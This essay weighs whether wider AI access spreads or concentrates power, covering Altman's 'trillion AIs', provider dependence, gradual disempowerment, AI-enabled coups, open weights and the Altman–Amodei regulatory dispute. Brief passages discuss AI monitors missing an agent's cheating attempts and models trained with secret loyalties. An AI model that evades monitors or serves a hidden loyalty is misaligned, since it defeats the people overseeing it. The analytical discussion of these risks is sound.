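Access to AI does shift power in disputes that money or education used to decide. Seger and colleagues mention that people who struggle with formal language can use ChatGPT to write a complaint. A landlord will find it harder to ignore a tenant who can send a competent legal letter, and this requires no change to the law or to OpenAI's structure.

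Altman also expects people to build businesses. In a July interview on the podcast Invest Like The Best, he said OpenAI wanted to be the platform on which others build, not to swallow every startup, according to the Chinese journalist 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. He said he had always assumed that other developers would offer good, cheap models. In August he told David Senra that AI would soon produce the greatest boom in small businesses ever, but conceded that it was arriving more slowly than he had predicted, SiliconANGLE reported. If he is right, many more people will be able to earn a living without an employer's permission, though they will also depend on whoever sells them the AI.

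People can use AI to defend themselves too. In October, models had just found serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. In the interview *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Altman said that people hadn't yet used the models to look at everything on the internet, and that he expected them to find many more flaws. A hospital that can run a strong model on its own software may find a hole before a criminal does. But the criminal may have the same model, so the hospital benefits only if it can fix the hole quickly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made defence a main aim of the company's releases, but warned that it must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

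### Would a trillion AIs check one another?

Altman's most original argument for spreading AI is about having many AI systems instead of one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: OpenAI’s ‘Trillion AIs’ Future*, quotes the same October interview, in which Altman says he prefers "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" to one vastly superior mind. He reasons that society is robust because many people collaborate and keep each other in check. He had feared that AI was heading towards one centralized mind, but now thinks teams of agents that check and compete with each other are more promising.

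A trillion AIs would be about 120 for every person on Earth. But the number matters less than how different they are. Suppose three AI monitors each miss 10% of an agent's attempts to cheat. If they make their mistakes independently, all three miss the same attempt only 0.1% of the time:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Three AI monitors that each miss 10% of tricks still miss 10% together if they are copies of one model and overlook the same ones, so the second and third add nothing. People check each other partly because they have different upbringings, interests and employers. A million agents running on the same model have one developer, who can change them all in an afternoon.

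Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, expects there to be only a handful of superintelligent systems. In Rodriguez's summary of her podcast interview with him, those systems would control the robot armies and the information people see. He therefore wants democratic processes to choose their values. Altman's picture and Kokotajlo's can both be true, because a trillion agents could all be instances of five models. For Altman's picture to spread power, different developers would have to build the agents, different people would have to control them, and Altman would have to want OpenAI's share to stay limited.

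### What the provider keeps

People who use AI through a company's service depend on that company to set the price, decide how the model should behave and keep the service running. In the Carlson interview, Altman said that philosophers and ethicists advised on the rules for ChatGPT's behaviour, but that he and the board made the final decisions. He added, "The person you should hold accountable is me."

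Customers have some influence over OpenAI, including over how it charges them. A Chinese account of the October interview, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), reports that OpenAI planned to stop charging by the token for its next models and quote one price for a whole task. Customers objected strongly. They would rather pay by the token, even if that cost more, than accept a price they couldn't examine. Large customers can win an argument like this because OpenAI needs their money, but people with free accounts have little bargaining power.

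Companies also withdraw products. 虎嗅网 reported from the Senra interview that OpenAI gave up its video generator Sora and its Atlas browser to free scarce compute and staff for work it considered more important. This was an ordinary business decision, and users could find other video tools. The loss would be more serious if a school or a small firm had organised its work around a model that the provider then replaced.

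A hidden change is worse, because users can't respond to what they don't notice. Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, describes such a case in his 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Anthropic had adopted a policy that could silently worsen its model's answers when someone appeared to be using them to train a competing system. Researchers protested, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski mainly objects that Anthropic assumed it had the right to make this decision. The reversal shows that public criticism can restrain a provider, but only once people know what it is doing.

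Equal access to a service also doesn't mean equal use of it. Suppose a firm spends $20 million a month on AI, a person spends $20, and both pay the same price p for each unit of use:

($20,000,000 ÷ p) ÷ ($20 ÷ p) = 1,000,000

If a firm spends a million times as much on AI as another buyer and both pay the same price, the firm gets a million times as much AI. Lowering the price gives both of them more but doesn't narrow the ratio, and a bulk discount for the firm would widen it.

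Using a million times as much AI will seldom bring a million times the power, since each extra hour of an agent's work tends to be worth less than the one before. For many purposes, the difference in use hardly matters. Someone who wants to understand a diagnosis loses nothing when a bank runs a million agents, and Altman's promise of abundance is convincing for uses like this. It is much less convincing for someone who is suing that bank, competing with it or campaigning against it. That person may lose a lot, because the outcome depends on how much each side can do relative to the other.

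OpenAI can already use far more AI than its subscribers can. Altman disclosed in October that the company had spent about $10 million of compute on a single proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, according to 虎嗅网. A person paying $20 a month would need more than 41,000 years to spend that much. Anyone can use a published proof, so this unequal use can still benefit everyone. But if OpenAI used the same compute for a product or a political campaign, it would keep the advantage for itself. Altman said in New Delhi that most of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centers by the end of 2028, according to Digital Watch. If so, whoever allocates that capacity will have a kind of power that subscribers don't.

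### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence even if everyone had AI and nobody tried to seize control. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they can't function without human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does most of this work more cheaply, these institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

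Competition makes the process hard to stop. A firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that replaces them, and a state that holds back its AI fears falling behind its rivals. The changes also reinforce each other, and no single step has to look like a loss of freedom. Companies that earn most of their income from AI can lobby for laws that suit them, while a government that taxes those companies depends less on taxing its citizens' wages.

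Access to a chatbot doesn't remove this danger, because it gives people a service without making anyone depend on them. Subscribers can cancel, but that gives them less leverage than workers have when they strike. People's votes would still count, and voters could tax AI companies or own shares in them, as the wealth fund proposals intend. The argument is theoretical, and its nearest evidence comes from countries that live on oil revenue. Some are dictatorships that neglect their citizens, but Norway, which was already a strong democracy before it found oil, is still a democracy and looks after its citizens. This suggests that countries should strengthen their institutions before those institutions stop depending on people.

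Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on safety at OpenAI, doubts that markets will force people to give up control. On his blog, Windows on Theory, he argues that the economy is ultimately about what people value, and that they value goods partly because other people do. He thinks AI will change those values in ways that are hard to predict but won't make people irrelevant. His argument is a fair objection to treating the loss of control as inevitable. But markets respond to what people can pay for, so someone who owns nothing and whose labour is worthless will have little influence on them, whatever that person values.

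*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about sudden seizures of power. Anyone who wants to take over a country has always needed help from many people who can refuse, such as soldiers who may decline to fire or officials who may leak the plan. AI systems that could do these people's work might remove that obstacle. Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways this could happen: leaders replace staff with AI that is loyal only to them, someone secretly trains a loyalty into models that others then use, or a small group keeps the most dangerous capabilities to itself.

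Giving a billion people last year's model would offer little protection if one office had exclusive use of a far stronger one. Secret loyalties are an even bigger problem for Altman's trillion AIs, since wider adoption would spread them to more companies and ministries. Still, Davidson and his co-authors partly support Altman, because one of their remedies is to share powerful capabilities among several independent parties. The most important of these are the ones able to stop a coup, such as courts, legislatures and rival branches of government. The researchers also want audits for hidden loyalties and rules that make models refuse to help with a coup, but consumer access provides none of these safeguards.

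### Do open weights solve the problem?

If people can download a model's weights, its developer can no longer raise the price, quietly change the model or take it away. Open weights therefore make people much less dependent on a provider. Firms with more compute still have an advantage, because a large model needs expensive chips to run, and a firm with more chips can run more copies.

Open models also leave the newest capabilities with the labs. According to 虎嗅网, Altman said in October that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than the best from any Chinese company. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models. Anyone may modify those models, but few can afford to train their successors, and the companies decide whether to publish the next one.

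In July 2026, American AI companies were divided over open weights. SiliconANGLE reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta wanted American developers to release more open models to avoid losing customers to Chinese competitors, while Anthropic refused to endorse such models. OpenAI had released a few open-weight models but kept its best ones closed, and Anthropic had released none. These positions fit the companies' interests. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model, and Microsoft can rent them servers, whereas Anthropic makes its money by selling access to closed models. Declining to endorse open weights is a much weaker position than asking a government to ban them.

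Konwinski takes a middle position. He rejects "openness at all costs" and accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. But he objects to a few companies deciding who may do frontier research, while the universities behind many of the field's breakthroughs can barely get access to the resulting systems. He proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where scientists from many institutions could use frontier-scale compute and the best models without joining an AI lab.

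Konwinski's model is the internet, which stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed shared protocols that no company owned. The comparison is limited because a protocol costs almost nothing to copy, whereas training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, by Konwinski's account. Open protocols also didn't stop a few companies from dominating search and social media. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the largest labs' budgets. It would be more useful as a source of independent expertise, since outsiders who understand the best models can tell a legislature when a lab's claims are wrong.

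Barak is inspired by the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s, who wanted to turn computers from instruments of large organisations into tools of liberation. They succeeded because computers became small and cheap. He admits that AI is moving the other way, since developers gain intelligence by adding compute, data and power, and he fears that concentration could be the "default path". He also worries that the United States is falling behind in open-weight AI and that closed models face more and more restrictions. He thinks people can still choose how to trade off efficiency, safety and autonomy. That is true, but falling prices helped the hobbyists, and supporters of decentralized AI will need laws or public money instead.

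Misuse is the main reason to keep some weights closed, but a policy that depends on secrecy may delay access only briefly. Seger and colleagues describe two cases in which restrictions failed. Google published a method for imitating the subject of an image but withheld the code, and within 11 days someone had reproduced it and released a version. Meta gave its LLaMA model only to selected researchers, and the weights leaked a week later.

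The value of that time depends on the danger. If an open model finds a flaw in a web server, the server's owner can use the same model to find and fix it, sometimes within days. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, a vaccine may take months and reach many people too late. This makes a single rule for all open weights hard to defend. Seger and colleagues point out that a developer can share a model partially, by letting researchers study it on the developer's servers or by releasing it in stages. Those options reduce misuse, but the developer still decides who gets access.

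### Altman's quarrel with Anthropic

Altman's deeper concern is that people will centralize AI out of fear. He told Senra he feared that AI might escape human control, and that people anxious to prevent this would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". In October he told Politico that some people thought AI was so dangerous that a single lab should hold it and share the gains. He understood the view but called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*).

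SiliconANGLE took the remark to Senra as a veiled reference to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Denise Dresser had been blunter in her April memo to OpenAI staff, which said Anthropic's story rested on the idea that a small elite should control AI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called that description a caricature.

Amodei's statements in 2026 support Brundage. In his January essay "The Adolescence of Technology", he warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (quoted in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). A passage preserved on the personal blog cyanbane says that the industry's leaders "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power." In February, Amodei told an Indian podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in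 AI companies, which had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune (2026)).

Amodei turned this into policy on 10 June in "Policy on the AI Exponential". The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that he also borrowed from Tolkien, choosing the scene in which two hobbits try to rouse the slow tree-creature Treebeard to defend his forest. Amodei wanted to show how slowly governments were reacting, whereas Altman had used the ring to explain why nobody should hold power over AI.

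Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas of risk, including cybersecurity and biological weapons, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Under his proposal, the government could block a dangerous model much as it grounds an unsafe airplane, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026).

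Altman wrote in the April post that the democratic process must stay more powerful than companies. But the federal plan OpenAI published eight days before Amodei's essay would not let the government block a release. Amodei would give an elected government that power, which puts him closer than Altman to the April post on this point. Neither man proposes that one lab should own AI, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Politico that the company's rules would apply only to frontier models.

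The memo leaves out the better reasons to be suspicious of Amodei's plan. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* did so, comparing the plan to drug companies writing approval rules so costly that no generic medicine could reach the market. Testing could shut out newcomers if they had to pay for it, or if Anthropic's staff helped write the tests. A rule limited to frontier models would spare most small developers, but not one that was about to catch up with the leaders. The government could also use its power to block unsafe models against companies it dislikes.

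Anthropic is most open about wanting to keep power from spreading when it comes to chip exports. *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic wanted tighter export controls, while Altman again described the contest as one between democracies and authoritarian governments. Denying China advanced chips leaves more of the world's compute with American companies. That isn't decentralization, though someone who most fears an authoritarian superpower may consider it worthwhile.

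Altman favors less decentralization of the most capable AI than his interviews suggest. When he described three endgames for AI to OpenAI's staff in October, he opposed the one in which a single company stops everyone else. He leaned towards an international agency like the one for atomic energy, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). He also told them that OpenAI could not give up its competitive advantage while it waited for others to agree. Both men therefore want some public authority over the most capable models, and each leads a company racing to build them.

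### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Altman believes people will use AI for "orders of magnitude" more good than bad, but he admits that under the lighter regulation he favors, "some bad things are going to happen" while society adapts. TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things"* (2026) quotes him at greater length. He would not accept catastrophic risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI. His claim about the balance of good and bad is empirical but hard to test, because researchers can count frauds more easily than businesses that would not otherwise exist.

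Other factual disputes are easier to investigate. Researchers can measure whether defenders fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them, whether open models help novices do dangerous work, and whether different companies' models make the same mistakes. Economists could count how many new labs appear after a testing law takes effect. Evidence that testing kept newcomers out would strengthen Altman's warning about safety and concentration. Amodei's position would be stronger if newcomers passed the tests easily and several releases failed for good reason.

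Altman and Amodei could agree on all of this and still disagree about rules. Suppose both accepted that wider access would cause 10,000 more frauds a year and help a million people start a business. One might think the government should stop the frauds because the victims never agreed to the risk, and the other might think adults should be free to use a tool most of them will use well. They would also have to decide how much present freedom to give up to reduce a small chance of irreversible disaster, and better statistics would inform that decision without settling it.

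Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, summed up Altman's message as "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful". Marcus leaves out Altman's argument that people deserve control over their own tools, but he does draw attention to who gains and who loses. Someone who loses their savings to an AI scam may get none of the benefits Altman is counting, and neither Altman nor Amodei has any special authority to accept that loss on the victim's behalf.
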